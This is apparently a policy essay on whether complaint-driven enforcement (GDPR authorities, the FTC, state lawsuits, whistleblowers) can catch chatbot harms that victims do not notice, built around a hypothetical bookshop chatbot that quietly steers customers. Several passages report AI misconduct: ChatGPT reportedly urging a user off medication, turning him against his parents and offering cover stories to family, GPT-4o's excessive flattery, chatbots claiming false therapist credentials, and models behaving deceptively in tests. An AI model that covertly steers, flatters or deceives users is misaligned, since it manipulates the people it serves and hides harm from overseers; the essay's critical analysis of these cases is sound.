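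For example, a hypothetical authority might have 75,000 investigator hours a year and receive 10,000 complaints that take six hours each. The complaints use 60,000 hours, leaving enough time for 30 own-initiative investigations of 500 hours each. If complaints rise by a quarter, they take up all 75,000 hours and the own-initiative investigations stop, even though the authority has lost no staff. With the original 10,000 complaints, cutting the time per complaint from six hours to four would allow 70 investigations.

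To save time, the Spanish authority uses automated procedures to sort complaints by severity, and several other authorities group similar complaints and investigate them together.

In the European Commission's view, authorities can decide how to divide their resources among their tasks, so complaints need not always come first. The GDPR's requirement to investigate complaints "to the extent appropriate" also gives them some room to spend less time on trivial ones. But an authority that uses this freedom may have to defend its decision in court, and interviewees told FRA that people increasingly challenge authorities over slow responses. Officials therefore have good reason to deal with a complaint that has a deadline before an investigation that nobody has asked for.

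Resources cannot fully explain this, though. Hungary's authority, with 123 staff in 2023, had launched 3,332 own-initiative investigations since 2018, while France's, with 288, had launched 1,571. The two authorities may count investigations differently, but the gap suggests that priorities matter too. noyb also points out that the Dutch authority's budget grew by 62% between 2020 and 2024 without a significant increase in fines.

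Officials interviewed by FRA may have described their authority as overstretched because they hoped for a larger budget. FRA also did not measure how many more investigations the authorities would have opened with more resources. Still, such reports were widespread, and they fit the EDPB's figures. All but two authorities gained staff between 2020 and 2024, yet only five considered their staffing adequate.

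### What people complain about

Many of the breaches people report are easy to see. noyb's examples of obvious breaches are unlawful cookie banners and unanswered access requests, in which someone asks a company for a copy of their data. In Belgium, people who asked the data protection authority to mediate in 2022 were mainly concerned about direct marketing and other commercial practices, cameras and the use of images, and data protection at work.

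In these cases, the steps that Felstiner and colleagues call naming and blaming take little effort. Someone who receives an unwanted marketing email knows it is unwanted and can usually see who sent it. Someone who has sent an access request knows when she sent it and which company has failed to answer.

Misuse that happens inside a company's systems is much harder to spot. In December 2025, the Croatian authority fined a bank €1.5 million because it had no legal basis for using its mobile app to scan the phones of 433,922 people and collect a list of every program installed on them. Customers would have had little reason to suspect the scanning. However, the EDPB's summary does not record how the authority learned of it, so the case does not show that complaints failed.

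Staff at data protection authorities say that very few complaints concern sensitive data or the misuse of personal data online, but they do not think such misuse is rare. Many of those who spoke to FRA wanted more time for own-initiative investigations because these can find breaches that the people affected don't know about.

Authorities have other ways to find such breaches. Companies must notify them of certain data breaches, such as leaks, and authorities also inspect whole industries. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania jointly examined companies that rent out electric scooters and other vehicles for short periods. After Italy banned ChatGPT over concerns about its compliance with the GDPR, other authorities opened preliminary investigations into OpenAI, ChatGPT's developer, on their own initiative. The EDPB also coordinates a check of many organisations each year.

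Complaints can still help an authority decide where to look. After many people in several countries complained about Vinted, an online marketplace for second-hand clothes, the Dutch, French, Lithuanian and Polish authorities set up a joint working group to investigate it. But this method favours investigating companies that already attract complaints. A Danish official, speaking about organisations that never report a data breach, suggested that it might be more useful to inspect "those who we never hear from". The same reasoning could justify inspecting companies whose customers never complain.

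### How the TikTok case began

In September 2023, in a case involving manipulative design, Ireland's Data Protection Commission fined TikTok €345 million over its handling of children's data in the second half of 2020. The EDPB (2023) describes two pop-up messages that TikTok showed to users aged 13 to 17. The first appeared at registration and steered them towards a public account, which they got by pressing a button labelled "Skip". The second appeared when they posted a video and showed "Post Now" in bold, dark text beside a paler "Cancel" button. To post privately, a teenager had to cancel and then find the right setting.

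Like the chatbot in Anna's bookshop, the pop-ups left people free to choose but made one option easier. The EDPB concluded that the pop-ups did not present the choices neutrally, left the consequences unclear and breached the GDPR's principle of fairness.

Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened the TikTok case on its own initiative, but others had urged it to act. According to its *In the matter of TikTok Technology Limited* (2023), it had been monitoring how TikTok handled young users' data since January 2021. In April, a Dutch foundation asked it to investigate, as did the Dutch authority, which had already carried out an own-initiative investigation. The French authority made similar requests in May and July, after examining the app and website itself. The Irish inquiry began on 14 September. In a 2023 letter, *Holding TikTok accountable*, BEUC, the umbrella organisation for European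 consumer groups, said that it and 18 of its members had alerted three EU enforcement networks to their concerns about TikTok two years earlier.

The Irish decision's account of how the inquiry began mentions no complaint from a child or parent. The case shows that "own-initiative" is a broad category, which can include inquiries where other authorities and campaigners have already done much of the early work. This is another reason to be careful with statistics that divide cases into complaints and own-initiative investigations. The Dutch foundation's submission, for example, had much in common with a complaint, but it did not make the inquiry a complaint case.

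The finding on manipulative design came later still. After a year of investigation, the Irish authority sent a draft decision to its counterparts in September 2022. The Berlin authority objected, the two sides could not agree, and the EDPB ordered Ireland to add a finding that the pop-ups were unfair. The Irish authority's original findings had not included this breach, according to the law firm Matheson's *DPC fines TikTok €345m for GDPR violations concerning children's data*. Trained investigators who were already examining the platform's settings did not propose the finding, so a 13-year-old could easily fail to recognise a "Skip" button as a reason to complain.

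The finding may be overturned, because TikTok has asked the EU courts to annul the EDPB's decision. The EDPB still listed the case as ongoing in its report for 2025. The CJEU confirmed in *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026) that a company can challenge such a decision directly, which should make it easier for TikTok to have its arguments heard. The €345 million fine also covers several breaches, including public default settings, so it is not a measure of how seriously the authorities took the pop-ups.

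### What fines leave out

A complaint can succeed without leading to a fine. Authorities have settled over 20,000 complaints amicably, typically with a result that satisfies the complainant. One official told FRA that in many cases "with just one phone call from us, the matter is sorted out". For someone who only wants a copy of her data, a phone call may be better than a fine after a long investigation.

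Counting only fines can greatly understate what authorities do, because they can also issue warnings, reprimands and orders. In 2022, the Spanish authority received 15,128 complaints and, by noyb's count, issued 378 fines, equivalent to 2.5% of the complaints. It adopted 774 decisions that imposed some corrective measure, or 5.1%. German authorities received 32,300 complaints and adopted 3,261 such decisions, or about 10%. These percentages are rough, since some decisions came from investigations the authorities opened themselves or from complaints made in earlier years.

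An authority does its job when it rejects an unfounded complaint. Staff at the authorities told FRA that a large majority of complaints were trivial or unfounded, but they have an interest in saying so because it makes a low fine rate look more reasonable.

noyb, for its part, is a litigant that regularly argues with authorities over its own complaints, and it chose a statistic that puts them in a poor light. It also contrasts Spain's 378 fines with the 3.7 million speeding tickets issued there in the same year, excluding the Basque Country and Catalonia. The comparison is less fair than it looks, because police officers and cameras catch speeding drivers without waiting for anyone to complain. It is a better argument for proactive enforcement than for handling complaints more strictly.

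noyb does have evidence that fines matter. In its survey of data protection professionals, 67.4% said that a decision including a fine against their own company would make its decision-makers favour better compliance. An authority that settles complaints one at a time may satisfy each complainant while the company continues to treat everyone else in the same way. This is a serious drawback when most of those affected never complain.

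Complaints have also led to some of the largest GDPR cases. According to noyb, its two biggest cases against Meta ended in fines of almost €1.6 billion after the EDPB intervened. Complaint-driven enforcement can therefore reach powerful companies and complicated practices, at least when the complainant is an organisation with lawyers and the patience to pursue a case for years.

### How far the comparison with chatbots goes

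The GDPR record is a better guide to what happens after someone complains than to how many people would complain about a manipulative chatbot, because so many GDPR complaints concern things that people can see for themselves. A chatbot that discreetly steers its users is harder to notice than an unwanted email, and in that respect it is more like the Croatian banking app.

Many GDPR violations are also easier to prove than chatbot harms. Someone whose request goes unanswered still has the dated message they sent, and TikTok's pop-ups had fixed wording and buttons that an official could examine on a phone. A chatbot writes a new reply for each customer, so one conversation is weaker evidence of what it tells other customers.

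The GDPR also lets people follow up a suspicion by asking a company for the data it holds about them. Anna could request a record of her conversation if the shop had kept one. But the shop's instruction to favour a certain title is not information about her, so an access request would probably not reveal it. An inspector could order the shop to hand it over, or try the chatbot while posing as a customer. However, some officials told FRA that neither the GDPR nor their national law allowed them to search under a false name or make purchases under a concealed identity.

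The TikTok case is encouraging in one respect. The EDPB judged the pop-ups by how they presented the choices, without having to identify a child who would otherwise have kept her account private. An authority that could judge a chatbot the same way would not have to work out which book Anna would have bought from an even-handed list.

Crowding out might also work differently for chatbots. Few people would report subtle steering, so those complaints alone would probably not overwhelm an authority. But if the same staff also had to answer every complaint about billing errors, faulty products and rude replies, they could spend most of their time on problems customers had already noticed.

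## Why do complaints slow down when the company is in another country?

Some people notice a problem, work out who caused it and complain, but the company has its main EU base in another country. Under the GDPR's one-stop shop, that country's data protection authority leads the case. If Anna lived in Austria and the bookshop had its main base in Ireland, she could complain to the Austrian authority, but the Irish one would investigate.

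The EDPB's report for 2025 includes a chart of the steps. The lead authority investigates, shares what it learns with the other authorities concerned, and sends them a draft decision. If they object, it can revise the draft. If it rejects their objections, it refers the dispute to the EDPB, whose decision is binding. The lead authority then adopts a final decision on that basis, and the authority that received the complaint informs the complainant.

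### One complaint, 1,681 days

On 25 May 2018, the day the GDPR began to apply, noyb filed a complaint in Austria against Facebook on behalf of a user, Lisa Ballmann. Facebook had told users to accept new terms of service or delete their accounts. Ballmann called this "forced consent" and argued that Facebook had not made clear which legal ground it relied on for each use of her data.

Most of the dates below come from *Lisa Ballmann v European Data Protection Board* (2025), in which the General Court, the EU's lower court, ruled on Ballmann's request to see the case file. The date of the Irish inquiry comes from the Irish Data Protection Commission's final decision (2022).

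| Step | Date | Days since the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Ballmann complains in Austria | 25 May 2018 | – |
| Austria forwards the complaint to Ireland | 30 May 2018 | 5 |
| Ireland opens an inquiry | 20 August 2018 | 82 |
| Ireland sends a draft decision to the other authorities | 6 October 2021 | 1,143 |
| Ireland refers the dispute to the EDPB | 25 July 2022 | 292 |
| The EDPB issues a binding decision | 5 December 2022 | 133 |
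| Ireland adopts the final decision | 31 December 2022 | 26 |

Forwarding the complaint took only five days. More than two thirds of the time passed between the opening of the inquiry and the draft, although the Data Protection Commission described the essential facts as "simple and not in dispute". It considered only the legal assessment difficult. Ballmann's side accused the commission of failing to investigate the relevant facts.

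The dispute between the authorities added another 451 days, but it changed the result. According to noyb, the Irish draft had accepted Facebook's legal justification for using people's data. Several other authorities objected. Digital Policy Alert's *EDPB binding decision 3/2022 on Meta Ireland's Facebook behavioural advertising processing* records that the EDPB told the Irish authority to find a breach of Article 6 of the GDPR, which requires a legal basis for any use of personal data.

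Ballmann had little part in these later stages. After she received the draft, she and the Irish authority disagreed about whether it was confidential, and she was no longer involved. Facebook's parent company, Meta, could comment on the other authorities' objections, but she could not. In July 2025 the General Court ruled, in a case about her request for the file, that a complainant's right to see it does not depend on the decision going against her. The European Commission has appealed. Meta's challenge to the binding decision was still pending when the EDPB published its report for 2025, more than seven years after the complaint.

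### Different rules and few deadlines

Cross-border cases also take longer because each country has its own procedures. noyb's *EU pledged to improve GDPR cooperation* lists differences in how authorities hear the parties, share evidence and issue a valid decision. According to MediaLaws' *New EU Procedural Rules for Cross-Border Cases*, the rules on the form, admissibility and rejection of complaints also varied, depending on the country where someone complained and the authority that led the case. A complaint that was acceptable in one country could therefore be rejected in another.

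The GDPR also sets no deadlines for several stages of the process, as the European Commission (2023) acknowledged when it proposed a reform. noyb says even a simple case, such as an unanswered access request, can take five years or more. Delays that long are far from typical, since noyb also reports that authorities take about eight months on average to decide.

However, legal deadlines don't guarantee quick decisions. Austrian law gives the national authority six months to decide, but noyb's *Austrian data protection authority slammed by CJEU* (2025) describes three-year waits for a decision on an illegal cookie banner.

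### Why have a lead authority at all?

Without a lead authority, the bookshop could face separate investigations in 30 countries: the 27 EU members and the three other countries that apply the GDPR. One authority might order it to label promoted titles, another might ban its chatbot from promoting them, and a third might find nothing wrong. A lead authority gives the bookshop one regulator to deal with and one decision to follow.

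Customers can benefit too, because one complaint in Austria can lead to a decision that changes what the company does in Portugal, without the Portuguese authority repeating the investigation. The lead authority is also close to the company's offices and records, and the other authorities can object if it is too lenient, as they did in Ballmann's case.

Everyone has to wait if the lead authority is slow. A company with no base in the EU has no lead authority, so national authorities can investigate it separately, which may be faster but can produce conflicting results. In 2025, the EDPB widened its ChatGPT taskforce to cover generative AI so that authorities investigating such companies could exchange information.

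### The Irish bottleneck

Ireland's record in cases against the large technology companies drew heavy criticism in the GDPR's first five years. In May 2023, the Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a human rights organisation, reported that the EDPB had overruled 75% of the Irish authority's decisions in EU-level cases. According to The Irish Times' *Three quarters of Irish data watchdog's data privacy decisions since 2018 overruled* (2023), only one other country had been overruled in this way, and only once. The ICCL also reported that the Irish authority had closed 83% of its cross-border complaints through "amicable resolution", a settlement between the complainant and the company.

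About two weeks later, ICCL lowered the 75% figure to 67%. ICCL's *5 years* (2023) explains that the EDPB had added a missing decision to its public register. The two percentages would fit six overruled decisions out of eight, then six out of nine. The exact percentage matters less than the small number of decisions. ICCL's *EU Big Tech enforcement reaches crisis point ahead of 5-year anniversary* (2023) counts only eight final Irish decisions in big investigations since 2018.

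ICCL did not think money was the main problem, since Ireland's data protection budget had become the fifth largest among the countries that apply the GDPR. But Ireland's cases were unusually demanding. Seynaeve reports in *GDPR poorly enforced against 'Big Tech', says Irish association* that 87% of the cross-border complaints Ireland received concerned the biggest technology companies, which can afford to contest every step.

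Ireland has since become more productive. In 2024, it concluded four large cross-border inquiries, with fines of more than €652 million, according to IAPP's *Key takeaways from Ireland's DPC annual report*. It also resolved 8,418 cases amicably that year. That total includes domestic cases, so it is not comparable with the 83%, but it suggests that settlement is still the usual way cases end.

### What no disputes in 2025 might mean

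Across all countries, authorities registered 414 new cross-border cases in 2025 and adopted 572 final decisions under the one-stop shop. Many of those decisions would have come from cases opened in earlier years, so the figures do not show that authorities resolved cases faster than new ones arrived. The EDPB issued no binding decisions to settle disputes, and it presents this as progress in building consensus.

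This may well be right, because authorities that have worked together for seven years and have earlier binding decisions to guide them should disagree less often. Ireland's large fines in 2025 also suggest that authorities can now agree on at least some major cases.

But the number would also fall to zero if lead authorities brought fewer contentious cases to the draft stage, or settled them first. Other authorities might decide that an objection was not worth another year's delay. Telling these explanations apart requires knowing how many drafts drew objections and how many the lead authority changed in response, and the EDPB's annual figures include neither number.

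### New deadlines from April 2027

The EU has tried to speed up cross-border cases with *Regulation (EU) 2025/2518* (European Parliament and Council, 2025). It applies to complaints filed and own-initiative investigations opened after 2 April 2027.

The Regulation sets a common list of what a cross-border complaint must contain: the complainant's name and contact details, information that helps identify the company, and a description of the alleged breach. An organisation must also prove that it is properly constituted and, if it acts for someone, that it has that person's mandate. Authorities cannot demand further information before accepting a complaint, although national rules on matters such as language and signatures still apply. If the authority that receives the complaint accepts it, the lead authority cannot reject it as inadmissible.

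The receiving authority has six weeks to forward the complaint, and the lead authority has six more to confirm that the case belongs to it. It must then produce a draft decision within 15 months, though it can extend this deadline once, by up to 12 months, if the case is exceptionally complex. Straightforward cases can follow a simpler procedure with a 12-month limit. If other authorities object to the draft, the lead authority has three months after the objection period ends to revise it or refer the dispute to the EDPB.

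Under these rules, Ireland would have had to finish its draft in Ballmann's case by October 2019, or by October 2020 with the full extension. It finished in October 2021.

A decision remains valid if an authority misses a deadline, but a court must take the delay into account when it considers whether the authority has failed to handle a complaint. If the lead authority misses an extended deadline, another authority that has warned of an urgent need to act can adopt temporary measures in its own country.

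Campaigners doubt that this will be enough. During the negotiations, noyb warned that the new rules would make procedures slower and more complex, and that a lawsuit over a delay could take years. *A missed opportunity for enforcement*, by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, welcomes the duty to issue a decision in every case but argues that the law falls short overall. Even without the extension, 15 months is almost twice the eight-month average noyb cites. The deadlines should therefore help most with the slowest cases, and could slow the others if authorities treat the limit as normal.

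Investigations that authorities open on their own initiative also benefit from the rules on sharing information and resolving disagreements. However, the 15-month deadline normally runs from when the lead authority confirms its competence after receiving a complaint. The European Parliament and Council did not specify an equivalent starting point for cases that begin without a complaint, so it is unclear how firmly the deadline applies to them.

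From 2027, the EDPB will also have to publish how many cross-border cases began with a complaint, how many began on an authority's own initiative, and how long each kind took on average. This will fill part of the gap in the GDPR statistics, but the Regulation does not require separate figures for the fines from each kind of case.

### When one person's complaint is settled

The Regulation also creates an "early resolution" procedure for complaints about people's rights over their own data, such as the right to get a copy of it or have it deleted. If an authority has evidence that the company has ended the alleged breach, it can treat the complaint as resolved unless the complainant objects within four weeks. Matheson's *GDPR Procedural Regulation* points out that this differs from Ireland's amicable resolution, because the authority decides that the problem is over instead of helping the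 two sides reach an agreement.

Like other settlements, both procedures can resolve one person's complaint while the practice continues for everyone else. Suppose a company makes €1 from each of a million customers through an unlawful practice, and 1,000 of them complain. If it settles with each complainant for €50, it pays €50,000 and keeps €950,000, so it has little reason to stop.

Companies may also learn that they can safely delay compliance. noyb says that the Austrian authority drops large numbers of proceedings when companies comply at the last minute, sometimes after years of dispute. Seynaeve notes that the EDPB's guidelines advise against amicable resolution for repeated breaches or cases that affect many people. But an authority can follow that advice only if it recognises that a complaint is part of a wider pattern, which is difficult when most affected people have not complained.

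The Regulation allows the lead authority to pursue a wider breach after an early resolution but does not require it to. A complaint about unfair steering by a chatbot would probably not qualify for early resolution unless it also concerned something like a request for data. A shop could still offer a dissatisfied customer a refund and hope that she withdraws her complaint.

### Deadlines start with a complaint

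Faster procedures would be especially useful for complaints about chatbots. Facebook's terms of service were a fixed text that officials could still read years later. But a shop could replace its chatbot several times in the four and a half years that Ballmann waited, and investigators might no longer be able to test the version a customer had used.

Quicker results might also encourage reports from people who know that something went wrong but expect nothing to come of reporting it, like some of the Australian fraud victims. But a faster procedure wouldn't help Anna if she never suspects the bookshop, because no authority would have a complaint to forward and none of the deadlines would start to run.

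The European Parliament and Council call complaints "an essential source of information for detecting infringements", but they define a complaint as one that concerns the complainant's own data. If a researcher who had never been a customer discovered the shop's secret instructions, she could report them to an authority, but her report would not count as a complaint, so the deadlines for handling complaints would not apply.

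## Who complains when the victim does not?

People other than the victim can complain. A mother may see her son changing, a reporter may test a chatbot, a campaign group may read a company's technical papers, and an employee may know about an instruction that customers never see. Any of them can alert an authority to a practice that affects millions of people. This is the best argument that complaint-driven enforcement can catch harms victims don't notice, because the system can work as long as somebody notices.

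### What Americans report about chatbots

The FTC keeps consumer complaints in Consumer Sentinel, a database it shares with other law enforcement agencies. Unlike a European data protection authority, the FTC does not respond to each complaint. According to FedScoop's *Consumer complaints to FTC on AI tools*, the agency uses complaints to target investigations and tell the public about fraud trends. A spokesperson did not say whether the agency was using complaints to investigate any AI service.

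In 2025, when ChatGPT had about 700 million weekly users, Gizmodo requested a year of complaints about the chatbot for *‘This Was Trauma by Simulation’*, and there were only 93. Some people had trouble cancelling a subscription or had fallen for a fake ChatGPT site. One had followed the chatbot's advice on feeding a puppy, and the dog fell ill.

Other complaints described delusions and emotional crises. A user in Virginia had believed ChatGPT's stories of murder investigations and surveillance for weeks, and complained after more than 24 hours without sleep. A user in Florida described a long emotional and spiritual attachment to the chatbot, and complained after realising that it was all synthetic. Victims of conversational manipulation sometimes report it themselves, but these two complained only after the experience had become frightening or they had stopped believing in it.

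Such complaints are hard for an authority to use. Gizmodo could not verify them because the FTC had removed the identifying details. One person accused OpenAI of stealing a "soulprint". Another described their complaint as testimony "from within the system itself", as if ChatGPT had helped to write it. An official could easily dismiss both, but someone whom a chatbot had drawn into a delusion might well write like this.

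OpenAI's figures suggest that little of the problem reaches the FTC. In October 2025, the company estimated that 560,000 of its 800 million weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, according to the Pulitzer Center. Even if only a tenth of them lived in the United States, that would be 56,000 people in one week, compared with 93 complaints on all subjects in a year. These numbers don't give a complaint rate like Raval's, because many of those users would have been ill without ChatGPT and OpenAI calls its estimate uncertain.

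Complaints can also mislead an authority about what the harm is. FedScoop obtained about 200 complaints involving several AI companies, some of which protested OpenAI's removal of GPT-4o, a model some users had become attached to. One person described shaking and being unable to eat after losing it. An authority that only counted complaints might conclude that OpenAI should bring the model back, even if the attachment was the more serious problem.

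### When family and friends notice

In March 2025, a mother in Utah told the FTC that her son was having a delusional breakdown. She said ChatGPT was advising him not to take his prescribed medication and telling him that his parents were dangerous. She had tried to contact the company but could not find a phone number. Her son apparently believed the chatbot, so he had no reason to complain about it, but she could see what was happening to him.

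Friends can notice too. 404 Media's *How to Talk to Someone Experiencing 'AI Psychosis'* describes a man whose friend posted a request for a second opinion on a programming project. The man offered to look and became concerned when he found that none of the code made sense. He had not read the friend's conversations with a chatbot.

But a chatbot can also turn its user against the people most likely to notice the harm. ChatGPT reportedly did so in Utah, and the Virginia complaint mentions an "emotional separation from loved ones". The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) against OpenAI similarly alleges that ChatGPT, having persuaded Allan Brooks that he was making a mathematical breakthrough, offered him cover stories to tell his family. A person who lives alone may have nobody around to notice the conversations.

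Family and friends mostly see behaviour, so they are more likely to notice a breakdown than a biased recommendation. Anna's husband would see a novel on the bedside table, but he would know no more about the shop's instructions than she does unless he had asked the same chatbot for a book and compared the answers.

### What set off the known cases

The table lists prominent cases involving chatbots or AI-written messages, and who or what exposed each one. Several came to light in more than one way.

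| Case | What set it off | What there was to notice |
|---|---|---|
| Utah complaint about ChatGPT, 2025 | A relative | A son's breakdown |
| Allan Brooks's delusion, 2025 | The victim, after weeks | The supposed breakthrough was false |
| GPT-4o flattery, April 2025 | Users posting examples online | Extravagant praise |
| FTC investigation of OpenAI, 2023 | An organised complainant, by its own account | OpenAI's published warnings |
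| Meta's "therapist" chatbots, 2025 | Journalists | False professional credentials |
| Italy's Replika fine, 2025 | Press reports and the regulator's own checks | No age check and a deficient privacy policy |
| Secret AI persuasion on Reddit, 2025 | The researchers responsible | Their own email to the moderators |
| FTC inquiry into AI companies, 2026 | No stated trigger; companies had disclosed safety incidents | Security incidents and misbehaviour in testing |
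| Florida and Texas suits against OpenAI, 2026 | Relatives' lawsuits, news reports and outside research | Deaths, shootings and chat transcripts |

The GPT-4o episode is the best evidence that ordinary users can catch manipulation. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it had made ChatGPT excessively flattering, and users had been posting examples of absurd praise. But OpenAI said that people who tried it before its full release had seemed to like it. A milder version might have pleased users without provoking ridicule.

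The case against Replika, a companion app made by the US company Luka, began with press reports and preliminary checks by Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, according to its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025). The authority temporarily stopped the app from using Italians' data in February 2023 and fined Luka €5 million in April 2025. Luka has challenged the decision in court. The authority was concerned that some replies were unsuitable for children and vulnerable people, but it also relied on faults that anyone could check from outside. The app did not verify users' ages, and its privacy policy did not properly explain the legal basis for using their data.

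Journalists also had specific claims to check when chatbots on Meta's platform said they were therapists. 404 Media reported that the chatbots supplied licence numbers and credentials, and its investigation led four US senators to write to Meta. It is much easier for a reporter to check whether a licence exists than whether a chatbot has described five novels fairly.

Researchers from the University of Zurich spent months posting AI-written comments on Reddit's r/changemyview, a forum where people invite others to argue against their opinions. The accounts posed as a rape victim and a trauma counsellor, among others. eWeek's *University Ran Secret AI Tests on Users* reports that the researchers revealed this themselves by emailing the forum's moderators. The moderators' post telling members about it drew about 1,500 comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated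 posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The moderators also complained to the university, which had given the lead researcher a formal warning. The members were evidently willing to object once they knew, but a company that profits from steering people has little reason to disclose what it is doing.

The FTC's 2026 inquiry may also owe more to disclosure by the companies than to complaints. The agency confirmed the investigation but did not describe the conduct it is examining, according to *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (Bot Mutiny, 2026), a summary of press reports. The October subpoenas asked for documents about safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. They followed several incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively in tests, according to *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent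 safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). An inquiry prompted by hacking could still uncover evidence of manipulation, since the FTC can demand internal documents.

### How one state's case becomes another's

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. Eight more states did so in October, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026), and Texas followed on 23 October. These cases are not independent, so they don't show that ten authorities each found a problem on their own.

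Florida's complaint relies heavily on what other people had already found. It cites lawsuits by bereaved families, a newspaper's analysis of 47,000 ChatGPT conversations, and tests in which campaigners and a psychiatrist's research team posed as teenagers. It also cites a survey in which 23% of teenagers who used chatbots said they had felt manipulated or pressured, though they may not have known how or by whom.

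Texas then filed a suit that overlaps with much of Florida's. According to Bot Mutiny's *Texas Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over ChatGPT* (2026), the Texas petition cites a lawsuit by a dead teenager's parents, a complaint by the widow of a man killed in a Florida shooting, and a shooting in British Columbia. All three appear in Florida's complaint. The Texas press release, quoted in Klibanoff's *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* (2026), also repeats a long sentence from Florida's complaint almost word for word, changing "feigns human compassion" to "fakes human compassion".

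Reusing good evidence is not improper, and a second lawsuit can protect people the first does not reach. Texas wants a court to keep minors in the state off ChatGPT and to require independent approval of new models. It also directly alleges conversational manipulation, saying that ChatGPT pretends to have human emotions to win users' trust and keep them engaged. No court has ruled on these allegations. Klibanoff notes that the attorney general, Ken Paxton, was running for the US Senate with financial support from Elon Musk, who owns a competing chatbot. Politics, as well as the available evidence, may therefore have influenced which company Texas sued.

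Statisticians sometimes estimate how many cases remain hidden by comparing two lists, but the estimate will be too low if one list copies from the other. Suppose relatives report 40 cases and journalists find 30, with 12 on both lists. The relatives have caught 12 of the journalists' 30 cases, or 40%. If the two groups search independently, the relatives' 40 cases are also about 40% of the total, so the total is about 100. Together the two groups have found 58, so about 42 are missing. But if journalists find most of their cases by reading relatives' lawsuits, the overlap might be 24. The same calculation then gives a total of 50, with only 4 missing, because the journalists looked in fewer new places.

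No such calculation can reveal a type of harm that neither group can see. The table has the same limitation, because it includes only cases that somebody noticed. It contains deaths, delusions, false credentials and one confession, but no shop that quietly favoured certain products. Such shops may be rare, or nobody may have caught one.

### Organisations that complain for others

An organised complainant can search for breaches. The Center for AI and Digital Policy, a US campaign group, asked the FTC in 2023 to investigate OpenAI. Its complaint cited risks, such as bias and deception, that OpenAI had described in its own research papers and safety documents, so it did not need an injured user. The group's *In the Matter of OPEN AI* says that the FTC's investigation followed this complaint. The complaint may not have caused the investigation, since ChatGPT was already attracting much attention.

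Other organisations build on what relatives have found. When the American Psychological Association urged the FTC to investigate chatbots posing as therapists, it cited court cases brought by teenagers' families, according to *Psychologists sound alarm over AI ‘therapists’* in Becker's Behavioral Health. The association added clinical expertise and could explain, for example, why a chatbot that never challenges a patient's dangerous beliefs does the opposite of what a trained therapist would do.

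In Europe, Article 80 of the GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit organisation to complain for them, as Lisa Ballmann authorised noyb. Member states can choose whether to let such organisations act without anyone's authorisation. noyb claims that its cases account for about 40% of the total value of GDPR fines from 2018 to 2023. Its two largest cases against Meta make up most of this, so the figure is a poor measure of how many breaches such organisations find.

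Consumer law gives organisations more freedom. Under the EU's Representative Actions Directive, which has applied since June 2023, approved consumer bodies can ask a court to stop an illegal practice without proving that any individual lost money. They can also seek compensation for a group. The laws they can enforce this way include the EU AI Act. A consumer body could therefore sue Anna's bookshop even if it never identified her.

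The UK has a different tool, the super-complaint. The Enterprise Act 2002 lets certain consumer bodies complain about any feature of a market that appears to significantly harm consumers, and the Competition and Markets Authority must publish a response within 90 days. In 2018, the charity Citizens Advice filed one about the "loyalty penalty", the higher prices that companies charge customers who do not switch supplier. It estimated the cost at around £4 billion a year in markets such as mobile phones, home insurance and mortgages.

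The loyalty penalty is an example of organisations exposing a harm that many victims miss, because a loyal customer's bill looks normal. Citizens Advice could expose it by comparing what new and long-standing customers paid for similar services. A similar comparison would be harder for Anna's chatbot, because it writes a different answer for each customer and the shop does not publish a list of the titles it favours.

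An organisation could collect the missing evidence by holding test conversations. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Florida cites, posed as teenagers and obtained personalised plans for drug use and extreme dieting. One alarming transcript was enough to make its point, but testers would need many conversations and a fair standard of comparison to show that a bookshop favours a title. They might spend the money and find that the shop is honest. A group funded by donations therefore has good reason to investigate dangers to children first.

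### Groups that only an algorithm can see

The law on complaints works best when people know what they have in common. Borrowers from the same bank or parents at the same school can find one another and choose somebody to represent them. But a chatbot can sort people by patterns that none of them would recognise, so they may not know that they have anything in common.

Suppose the bookshop's software learns that customers who write late at night, in short sentences, tend to accept the first suggestion, so the chatbot pushes the favoured title harder with them than with other customers. These customers do not know that the group exists. Discrimination law protects people on grounds such as age, sex and ethnic origin, but not on when or how they write. If a complaint must come from a victim who can show that the practice affected her, or from an organisation she has authorised, there may be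 nobody in the group with standing (the legal right to bring a case).

European law partly answers this argument. In a 2022 case between Meta and the federation of German consumer organisations, the CJEU held that when national law lets an organisation act without authorisation from the people affected, it need not identify them individually in advance, and describing a category of people can be enough. In the United States, state attorneys general can sue under consumer law in their own name, so Texas can act without a member of any particular group coming forward.

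These rules help only an organisation or official who already suspects that the shop treats midnight customers differently. The pattern may exist only as numbers inside the software, and even the shop's managers may not know about it. No single customer's conversation would reveal it.

### What an employee can reveal

An employee who has seen the shop's instruction to favour one title can complain even if no customer has noticed any harm. She does not need to have seen an effect on customers herself, because the instruction shows what the shop intended. A copy of it would also be much stronger evidence than a customer's suspicion.

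The AI Office, the European Commission unit that supervises general-purpose AI models and certain AI systems, opened a whistleblowing tool in November 2025. Employees, contractors and others with a professional connection to a company that provides AI models can use it to report suspected breaches of the AI Act and answer the office's follow-up questions, all anonymously. Since August 2026, the EU's whistleblower rules have also protected people who report breaches of the Act from retaliation by their employer.

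The tool is not for customers, who have a separate complaint route under the Act. It also may not cover the most useful witnesses in Anna's case, the shop's employees, who see the chatbot's instructions but do not work for a model provider. They would have to report to a national authority instead, and they may not know which one. The shop probably rents the chatbot's underlying model from another company, whose staff may never see the shop's instructions.

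Few people need to speak up, but few people know. If twelve employees have seen the instruction and each has an independent 2% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report is:

1 − 0.98¹² ≈ 22%

If the shop tells only three people, the chance falls to about 6%. Both figures are invented, and employees do not decide independently, since one resignation or argument can prompt several to come forward. But a company can still lower the risk by telling fewer people.

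Former employees can help without leaking anything, by using their experience to analyse records that victims already have. According to Florida's complaint, Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI, examined Allan Brooks's chat logs and found that ChatGPT had agreed with Brooks in 86% of its messages and flattered him in 91%. His analysis only became possible after Brooks realised that the breakthrough was false.

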